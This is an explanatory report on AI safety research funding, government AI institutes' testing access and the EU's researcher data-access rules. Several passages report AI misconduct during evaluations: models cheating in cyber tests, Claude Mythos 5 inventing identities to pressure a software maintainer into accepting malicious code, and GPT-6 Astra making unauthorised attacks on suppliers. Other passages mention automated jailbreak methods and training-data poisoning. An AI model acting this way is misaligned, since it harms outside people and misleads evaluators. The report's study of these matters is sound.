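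Canada's programme is much smaller but covers a wider range of harms. The federal government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to run independent research as part of the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. Its directors initially planned to focus on current and emerging risks before any longer-term threat to human survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The first ten projects received C$100,000 each for a year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). By the end of 2025, CIFAR had awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, including one on the risks of companion chatbots (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

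The programme then reserved a round for teams led by social scientists and humanities scholars, offering up to C$70,000 a year for two years (CIFAR, 2025). *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists the eight winners. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will survey voters several times to find out whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive as people get used to it. The British persuasion experiment could not answer this because it measured the effect of single conversations. Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto, is testing when a chatbot's apparent empathy leads people to trust its medical advice too much. Both teams can recruit volunteers and create the conversations they need, so neither depends on a company's records.

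Canada plans to spend more, though not all of the money will go to outsiders. Its national AI strategy of June 2026 promised the Institute another C$50 million, along with C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* says the C$50 million is meant for emerging risks, technical research and evaluations of AI models.

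### Australia, the EU and the United States

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$30 million over four years. Chaney (2026), a member of the Australian parliament campaigning for a larger budget, argues in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that this is far too little and puts the British institute's funding at 16 times as much. Even if this ratio is only roughly right, it would explain why Australia has joined other countries' schemes, such as the Alignment Project, which its institute helps to fund. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* also lists a national research forum and joint tests with other governments.

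The EU pays for most of its research through Horizon Europe, a general programme that runs until the end of 2027. Safety projects compete for funding in its calls on trustworthy AI, which have supported ELSA, a network of universities and companies working on secure and safe machine learning, among others. The European Commission's AI Office also buys research directly. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with enforcing the EU's AI Act, divided into contracts on subjects such as loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These contracts can produce useful tests, but the Commission chooses the questions, so the work is not independent in the way that grant-funded research can be.

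In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. It planned to spend $20 million over two years, part of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and its first awards totalled $10.9 million. The programme covered the technical safety of systems that learn from data, including self-driving cars as well as chatbots. Researchers studying harms to users can draw on general health and social science budgets, as members of the team that tested chatbots' health advice did. Those budgets are vulnerable to political change, and in April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants for research on misinformation.

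DARPA, the US military's research agency, pays for work on whether AI can be trusted in combat. Its AI Quantified programme funds research into mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and its SABER programme develops ways to attack military AI to find weaknesses. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a further programme on understanding the inner workings of AI models, controlling them and making them harder to attack. That would bring American military funding close to the subject of the Alignment Project, but would do little for researchers studying teenagers who confide in chatbots.

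### Public computers

Even a team that studies only open models needs somewhere to run them. Each weight in a large model typically takes up two bytes of memory, so the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, occupies 810 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. A university would need at least 11 of these chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, to load the model, and more to do useful work with it.

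Public computing schemes give researchers computing time instead of cash. A scientist submits a short proposal, and if reviewers approve it, the project gets hours on a particular computer or credit with a cloud company. The NSF opened the pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the partners, so companies donate some of this public resource. A year earlier, a federal task force had estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

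Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI alone cost about £225 million, more than eight times as much as the whole Alignment Project, but researchers on AI harms have to share it with people designing drugs and modelling the climate. Australia's Department of Education lists A$32.2 million in its table of grants for a national AI computing service for research, slightly more than the four-year budget of the country's AI Safety Institute.

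Some plans for public computing are meant for other users or have not yet produced a computer. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) promises a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. It also promises more money for public computing through a Compute Access Fund, but describes this as help for small and medium-sized businesses. California's AI safety law of September 2025, SB 53, created a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but its work depends on the legislature funding it.

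The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University in Boston, solves a narrower problem. The NSF gave it $9 million so that researchers could study the internals of large open-weight models without owning the hardware. They can inspect and alter the calculations a model makes between receiving a question and answering it, which black-box access doesn't allow.

To test whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, a researcher uses a laptop to write a short program that specifies the model, a question, a description of the user as conservative or liberal, and the layer of the network to examine. The researcher sends the program to the Fabric's computers, where the model is already loaded and many researchers use it at once. The computers process the question, copy the activations at the chosen layer, finish the answer, and send back only the numbers that the researcher asked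 to keep.

If the activations differ between the two kinds of user, the model represents the difference but may not use it when answering. To check, the researcher can run the question again for the liberal user, replacing the activations at that layer with those recorded for the conservative user. If the answer changes to match the conservative user's, that is evidence that this part of the network affects the model's answers. Researchers can't do this experiment through an ordinary black-box service.

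### Open models as stand-ins

The Fabric can offer this only for models whose weights are public, but most chatbot users use commercial products. Some results from open models apply to those products better than others.

Open models are somewhat less capable than closed ones, though the gap has narrowed. In cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. A researcher studying an open model today therefore sees roughly the hacking ability that leading closed models had earlier in the year. The lag may be longer or shorter in other areas, such as emotional manipulation.

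Differences in training matter more for research on harms to users. Two equally capable models can respond very differently to a person in distress, because each company does its own final training on how its model should behave. The persuasion experiment found a large gap between two versions of GPT-4o, so it is risky to assume that an unrelated open model will behave like either. A researcher who downloads a model also doesn't get the parts of a commercial chatbot that lie outside the weights, such as hidden instructions, a memory of earlier conversations and filters that block some answers.

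Open models suit research on how AI systems work in general. A team can retrain one, remove a safeguard, or give several models of different sizes the same training. Other scientists can repeat the experiment years later because the company cannot withdraw the weights. Companies also support this work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to people doing safety research on open models.

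### How large are these sums?

Private philanthropy is similar in scale to the public programmes, and sometimes larger. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over the following five months. That was roughly £32 million at the time, more than the Alignment Project raised from governments, companies and donors together.

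There is no reliable figure for AI companies' safety spending to compare with these. The companies do not publish comparable accounts, and it would be hard to agree on what to count. For example, training a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack is safety work, but it is also part of making a product that businesses will buy.

The cost of a particular study is a better guide to whether the grants are large enough. A trial of a safeguard against a rare harm could need about 62,000 participants. Paying each of them only £10 would cost £620,000, before staff costs. That is more than the average Alignment Project grant and over three times the maximum grant from the Systemic AI Safety Grants or the Challenge Fund.

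## What do government AI institutes see, and what do they pass on?

Some governments pay outside researchers and also employ their own in AI institutes, state bodies that test and study advanced AI. Companies let some of these institutes examine models before release. Universities cannot get this access with grant money. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best known, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

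### How an institute gets access

The British institute, founded in November 2023, is a directorate of the government's science department. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on voluntary agreements, such as those it announced with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

In pre-deployment testing, a company typically gives the institute's staff access to a nearly finished model that stays on the company's computers. The testers give the model tasks, record what it does and tell the company what they found. The company can then fix problems before release, but the institute cannot force it to.

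Testers sometimes get a version without safeguards, the filters and training that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not how much damage someone could do with the model after getting past it. Institutes therefore measure ability on unprotected versions and test the safeguards by attacking protected ones. In February 2026 the British institute published an automated method of finding prompts that get past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

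Government AI institutes can get more than black-box access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the British and American institutes on the companies' safeguards in 2025, and uses the phrase "deep system access". Anthropic's own account mentions live scores from its misuse classifiers and documents on how its safeguards were built. A university team attacking the same safeguards would see only whether the model answered.

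Some institute staff also hold security clearance, so intelligence agencies can tell them which attacks the agencies fear most. Particle News reports that tests in the United States can take place in classified settings and that specialists from several agencies take part. But staff who build a test on secret information may be unable to describe the test to university researchers.

### The American institute's three names

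The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023. The following year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told CAISI to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign models, and to serve as the industry's main contact in government. Harms to ordinary users, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions, fall largely outside that mandate.

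The centre's access nevertheless grew. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that officials had renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the order promised a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing system, but the same article describes companies waiting for government approval before the process existed, which made the arrangement seem not fully voluntary.

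By November 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, though its officials have also begun reporting informally to a White House office.

### What the institutes publish

The British institute publishes a great deal. In its first technical results, in May 2024, it referred to the models it had tested only by colour. That November it published a joint evaluation with the American institute that named the model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two bodies did the same for OpenAI's o1 in December. The reports came out about four weeks and two weeks, respectively, after the models were released. An institute that tests a model before deployment can therefore warn the company before launch, while the public sees the results only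 afterwards.

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists many free tools. The most widely used is Inspect, software for testing AI models, which the institute released in April 2024. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring its answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records each step, so another team can repeat the test on a different model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Universities can use it too, but only on models they already have access to.

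Some of the institute's findings are about testing methods, and these help researchers who have no special access. The institute found that the usual limits on computing power make AI agents look less capable than they are, because agents solve harder problems when allowed to work for longer. A university with a small budget could therefore underestimate a risk. In July 2026 the institute also reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations, so a team that counts successes without checking how the models achieved them may be including results obtained by cheating.

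The institute also does research with outside scientists, as in the British persuasion experiment. It worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, to study how an attacker could corrupt a model by planting documents in its training data. They found that such an attack may be easier than experts had believed.

The EU's AI Office is both a regulator and a centre of expertise. The AI Act lets it demand information that other institutes can only request. Companies that follow its code of practice send it reports on the risks of their most advanced models. The Office publishes the code and guidance, but the public does not get the full reports.

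Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. It and Britain jointly led the test of AI agents that Kenya took part in, and the participants published lessons on testing agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Japan's institute publishes guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems, and in 2025 it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. Many of the institutes belong to an international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare methods.

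### One evaluation in detail

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built to be attacked safely. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers planted no way in, so a model has to find an unintended weakness.

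The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a computing infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

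Twelve runs are enough to show a large change. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12 is p¹². The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p for which that chance is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 74%

GPT-6.2 Astra might therefore fail as many as a quarter of its attempts on this network, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The model's performance against a real company is harder to predict. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute tested only OpenAI's models, so the results do not show whether Claude or Gemini would do as well. It expects to test other companies' models later.

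An outside team could build its own range and attack it with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model's safeguards would interfere. The team would need the version without safeguards to repeat the institute's experiment, and the complete records of each run to check how much the setup error helped.

### When a test went wrong

In July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found ten in which an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Mythos 5 invented several people to press a volunteer software maintainer into accepting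 malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of harm from any of the runs.

The institute had disabled the companies' safeguards and deliberately left the internet connection on. It acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. The access that makes an institute useful can therefore also endanger people outside the test.

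The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after noticing the leak. On 23 October it and Anthropic published separate analyses, which let readers compare the two accounts. But each had its own work to defend, since Anthropic had built the model and the institute had designed the test. An outside team with the full records could have provided a useful third check.

### What stays confidential, and who decides

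Companies strongly influence what the institutes publish, because an institute that releases something embarrassing or commercially sensitive against a company's wishes risks losing access to that company's next model. The institutes also have their own reasons for secrecy, since a full description of a working attack would help criminals exploit flaws that companies have not yet fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government report that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But outsiders cannot tell from that total how serious the flaws were or how many the companies fixed.

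An institute's published evaluations may also be unrepresentative of all the tests it has run. If companies object mostly to unflattering results, those are the most likely to stay private. Readers could check for this if each institute listed every model it had tested, with dates and the type of access, even when it had to withhold the findings.

American secrecy begins earlier, with the choice of models to test. Under the June order, a classified threshold determines which models the government previews, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. In August the White House settled a review process for closed models, whose weights the company does not release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear when, or whether, the details would become public. Without those details,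 outside researchers can't tell whether the government has missed a model it should have tested.

### Can institutes serve as a bridge?

Supporters of the institutes can argue that they connect the companies to everyone else, because a state body that companies trust with unreleased models can publish what it learns. The British institute has done this many times. What it passes on, though, is mostly conclusions and methods:

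| What the institute examined | What outsiders received |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards | A paper and a summary of the results |
| Companies' internal systems for monitoring AI | Early lessons and a discussion of open problems |
| Runs in which Mythos 5 acted against real people | Separate reports by the institute and Anthropic |
| Vulnerabilities in unreleased models | An approximate total |

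These reports are useful. Before the Zero Energy report, nobody outside a few organisations could have known that a model could break into such a network unaided. But a researcher who doubts a report's conclusion usually can't reanalyse the data behind it. The same is true of OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among its users, although the institute has less reason to present its results favourably because it has no product to sell.

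The institutes also appear to see much less usage data than their access to models might suggest. The British institute's list of publications includes studies of voters, fraud, persuasion and flattery, but it describes none of them as an analysis of a company's conversation records. The institute examined 177,000 tools that AI agents can use to find out what people use the agents for. With the companies' records, it could have counted the requests directly. Institutes seem to lack much the same data as universities on how many people are harmed in ordinary use.

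The institute could help outside researchers more without releasing dangerous material. For example, visiting researchers could analyse test records on the institute's computers, and the institute could check their papers for security risks before publication. Companies would have to accept this in their agreements with the institute, and some might share less as a result.

### The White House request of September 2026

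American companies make most of the models that the British institute is keenest to test. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

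On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and what followed. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

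A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) presents the White House's instruction as the reason Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. This explanation fits Anthropic's announcement, though the company has not confirmed it.

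The American position is reasonable in that a government whose well-defended networks could be broken into by a new model will want to repair them before anyone else learns how the model does it. The British would still get to test the model later. But later testing may be of little use, since the time for testing can already be very short, as it was with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a US review lasted until launch day, any flaw the British then found would already be in the public product.

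The dispute exposed a weakness in the British arrangement. The companies had agreed to cooperate with the institute, but it also needed the consent of the US government, which was not bound by those agreements. There had been warnings of this earlier in 2026, when, as Stan notes, the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government reversed that decision in the summer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

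A British law could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain. Companies would then have a commercial reason to press the US government for permission. If it still refused, a company might launch later in Britain, so a legal right would not guarantee early access to a foreign model.

### Since the request

The British institute kept working during the dispute because the request concerned unreleased models. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

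On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said that the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI had not immediately responded to questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the first report about Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 32 days.

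Narayan was also preparing changes to a cybersecurity bill, which would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. As Butcher describes them, the changes would not give the institute a right to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should depend less on early access, by helping British testing firms to grow and by working on ways to verify what AI systems and their developers do. They also warn it against becoming a research funder, though it already funds research through grants.

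The Zero Energy results of 1 December confirm that OpenAI still gives the institute versions of its models that the public cannot use. They do not show whether the institute has resumed testing models before release, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

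## How does the EU's right to data work, and what has it delivered?

The British institute relies on companies' agreement to test unreleased models, but EU law gives outside researchers a right to some companies' data whether or not the companies agree. The right comes from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services that entered into force in November 2022. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services designated by the European Commission that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most are social networks, online shops and search engines, but the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026.

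### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts and comments. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must provide the data without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. They don't have to work for a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need for their research.

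Article 40(4) gives only vetted researchers access to data that companies do not make public. A national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator, approves researchers for one stated project and then sends the company a formal demand for the data, known as a reasoned request.

Most of what researchers want from an AI company, including users' conversations, is not public, so Article 40(12) would give them little about ChatGPT beyond what a visitor can already see, such as the custom chatbots that users have published.

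Both rights cover only research on systemic risks, the kinds of large-scale harm named in the DSA. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists these as illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Many of the harms that people attribute to chatbots, including bad medical advice and encouragement of delusions, fit easily into these categories. Loss of control over AI, the subject of Britain's Alignment Project, is not on the list, though a researcher might argue that it threatens public security.

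### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

The right to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, a day after the Commission put its application portal online. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, applied that week for data on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above the links in its search results. It worries that people who read the summaries stop visiting news sites, which rely on visitors to fund their reporting. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, several Overviews in September 2025 still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, although he had left office in May.

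The organisation asked how many people visit a website after a search, and how many stay on Google's page and read the Overview. Only Google can count both groups. Even these figures could mislead, because Google may show Overviews mostly for simple questions that never led to many clicks. An A/B test, in which a company compares users randomly chosen to see a feature with users who do not see it, would give stronger evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets the detailed rules for Article 40(4) and gives A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can request.

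Every applicant has to meet seven conditions, which come from Article 40(8):

| Condition | What the application must show |
|---|---|
| Affiliation | Each researcher belongs to a research organisation |
| Independence | The researchers have no commercial interest in the project |
| Funding | Who is paying for the project, and how much |
| Security | The team can keep the data safe and confidential, and protect any personal data |
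| Necessity | The project needs these data, for this length of time |
| Purpose | The research will help people understand a systemic risk in the EU or judge a company's measures against it |
| Publication | The team will make its results public, free of charge |

AlgorithmWatch is not a university, so it has to show that it counts as a research organisation. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, accepts in its guide for applicants, *Article 40 DSA* (2025), that civil society groups can qualify if they do scientific research to support a public interest mission.

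Applicants can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. AlgorithmWatch chose the German coordinator, which can only give a preliminary opinion. Google has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision. It also decides on requests for data from Meta, TikTok, X and OpenAI.

The regulator has 80 working days to issue a reasoned request or explain why it cannot, and it can take longer if it gives reasons. A reasoned request specifies which data the company must provide, how, and when access must begin and end. The company might send the researchers files or let them work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they cannot take the data away. The regulator publishes an overview of each request on the portal, so later applicants can see what succeeded.

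Google would then have 15 days to ask for changes. The law, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, lets a company do this on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that providing them would create serious weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The company must also propose an alternative. If Google argued that daily click figures would expose a trade secret, for example, it might offer weekly totals. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions of access.

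If the regulator rejected Google's changes, Google could ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator would not have to take part, and its decision would stand if the two sides failed to agree. Google could also go to court at any time.

These are the longest times that the rules normally allow:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator assesses the application | 80 working days |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
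| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

The steps counted in working days add up to 145, or 29 weeks. With the other 30 calendar days, the whole procedure can last 233 days, or nearly eight months. Public holidays, extensions and court cases would add to that.

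Google would have to notify the regulator within three working days of giving access. It would also have to supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks, which define each variable. It could not limit the researchers' use of standard software in ways that hindered their work, unless the reasoned request allowed this.

More than a year after AlgorithmWatch applied for data, there is no public sign that it has received any. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote on 4 September that the organisation was "already using" its access as a vetted researcher, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that coordinators had not approved any Article 40(4) application. Bruns (2026) summarises her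 talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

AlgorithmWatch sent its first request, about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, on 17 February 2024, the day it expected the right to take effect. The Commission had not yet finished the detailed rules, which arrived 20 months later, long after the elections.

### The refused TikTok request

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes another early application. Their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election. TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage through live streams that earned money and influencers who hid that they were paid. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks.

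The team asked for some public material that TikTok's research tools did not supply reliably, including posts with particular hashtags. It also asked for non-public data, such as content users had reported, records of videos shared outside TikTok, and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. It applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, as soon as the portal appeared. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

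The application failed on five of the seven conditions: affiliation, independence, security, necessity and publication. The regulator must therefore have accepted the team's account of its funding and its argument that the research concerned a systemic risk. The team mainly struggled to prove that it could be trusted with the data and needed all of it.

One failure was over paperwork. Both universities employed their researchers full time, but the team had submitted the proof in a language the Irish authority did not officially use. Other failures were more substantial. The researchers had described their data security as they had in successful grant applications, but the regulator wanted more. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they should have treated the application as a legal procedure, because a company can challenge the regulator's decision in court. They now advise researchers to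 involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

These researchers were unusually well prepared, as two of them had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on Article 40, but they still failed to meet most of the conditions. However, they applied partly to see how the procedure worked, and did so before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published much of their guidance. They also defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data.

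Later applicants get more help. Weller described coordinators going through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval. The *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), in the Law Reform Commission's updated version, allows the Irish regulator to require more information from an applicant before it decides. These exchanges may prevent refusals over a missing translation, but each round takes time.

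### How many people have applied?

Researchers have used the new right much less than they expected to. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) covered 116 researchers between March and May 2025, before the rules were final. Of the 116, 103 planned to apply within a year of applications opening. They expected to submit 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months.

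Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened. The figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), a report on a meeting with the companies and coordinators.

49 / 448 ≈ 11%

Respondents' intentions are a poor forecast, especially since researchers had passed the survey on to interested colleagues. But the survey also shows why many might have given up. Only 16% of respondents had full funding for their planned applications, 58% named secure and stable funding as a barrier, and only 39% had access to a secure processing environment. The EU had given researchers a right to data without money for the lawyers, security measures and staff they would need to use it.

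Researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications that Germany's coordinator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Counting only refusals would therefore miss many unsuccessful attempts.

Most of the 49 applications concerned social media, but some were about AI features. Respondents to the Irish survey also had very different interests from researchers who study chatbots. Elections, public debate and public security were the main subject for 42% of them, and physical or mental well-being for only 3%. At the time, nobody could use Article 40 to request OpenAI's records, so the designation of ChatGPT may attract different applicants.

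Weller's statement in September is the latest clear report on approvals. Coimisiún na Meán has continued to revise its instructions, and in December 2026 its page for applicants, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, linked to a third version of its guidance. No approval appears to have become public since Weller spoke. The first approval should be easy to notice, because the regulator has to publish an overview of it on the portal.

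### Public data and the fine on X

There is a longer record for public data, because Article 40(12) did not depend on the delegated act. In the Irish survey, 27 researchers had applied to programmes that companies run themselves, many of them set up to meet this duty:

| Result | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Received all the data they asked for | 2 |
| Received some of the data | 16 |
| Received none of the data | 9 |

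This group is too small to give a reliable success rate. Even if the 27 were a random sample, the share of all applicants who receive everything they request could be from about 1% to 24%. The survey also does not distinguish unreasonable refusals from requests that were too broad. But the results fit the complaints that led the Commission to act against several companies.

In July 2024 the Commission preliminarily found that X was failing to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for this and other breaches, including shortcomings in its public ad archive. In June 2025 it accepted legally binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, some of which concerned data for researchers. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached their duty to give researchers adequate access to public data.

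Fines can be much larger than the one X received. The maximum is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments, as AliExpress did over data access. The process is slow. X was fined 17 months after the preliminary findings against it, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case.

Enforcement also does little for an individual researcher whose request a company has refused. The Commission invites researchers to report refusals, but it uses the reports to look for a pattern of breaches and does not rule on individual cases. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a company for breaking the DSA.

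All of these actions concern public data. The Commission also enforces Article 40(4), but companies have nothing to comply with under that provision until a coordinator issues a reasoned request. If none had been issued by September 2026, nobody yet knows how companies will respond or how firmly the Commission will act.

### What counts as "data"?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that this omission helps the companies, which prefer a narrow meaning. They tend to interpret the word as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. A researcher might also want the text of conversations or the written rules staff follow when deciding which replies are harmful.

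The official guidance supports the broader meaning. Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they can request any type of data if they meet the conditions. Its survey report explains that they can also request data from outside the EU if they show why they need it to study a risk within the EU. The delegated act's examples include users' comments, their histories on a service, data on how a company targets advertisements, and records of how it moderates content.

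Those examples come mostly from social media and shopping sites, but several have a clear equivalent at an AI company. Conversations with a chatbot are a form of user interaction, and the records of a filter that blocks dangerous replies resemble those of content moderation. The examples do not include training data, activations or weights. The list is not exhaustive, so a researcher could still ask for them, but a company would almost certainly object to handing over weights, citing security and trade secrets.

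Companies fear that researchers will go on "fishing expeditions", asking for large amounts of data in the hope of finding something damaging. While the rules were being written, companies also argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. That is a fair reply where the data are the same, but no company is known to sell private chatbot conversations.

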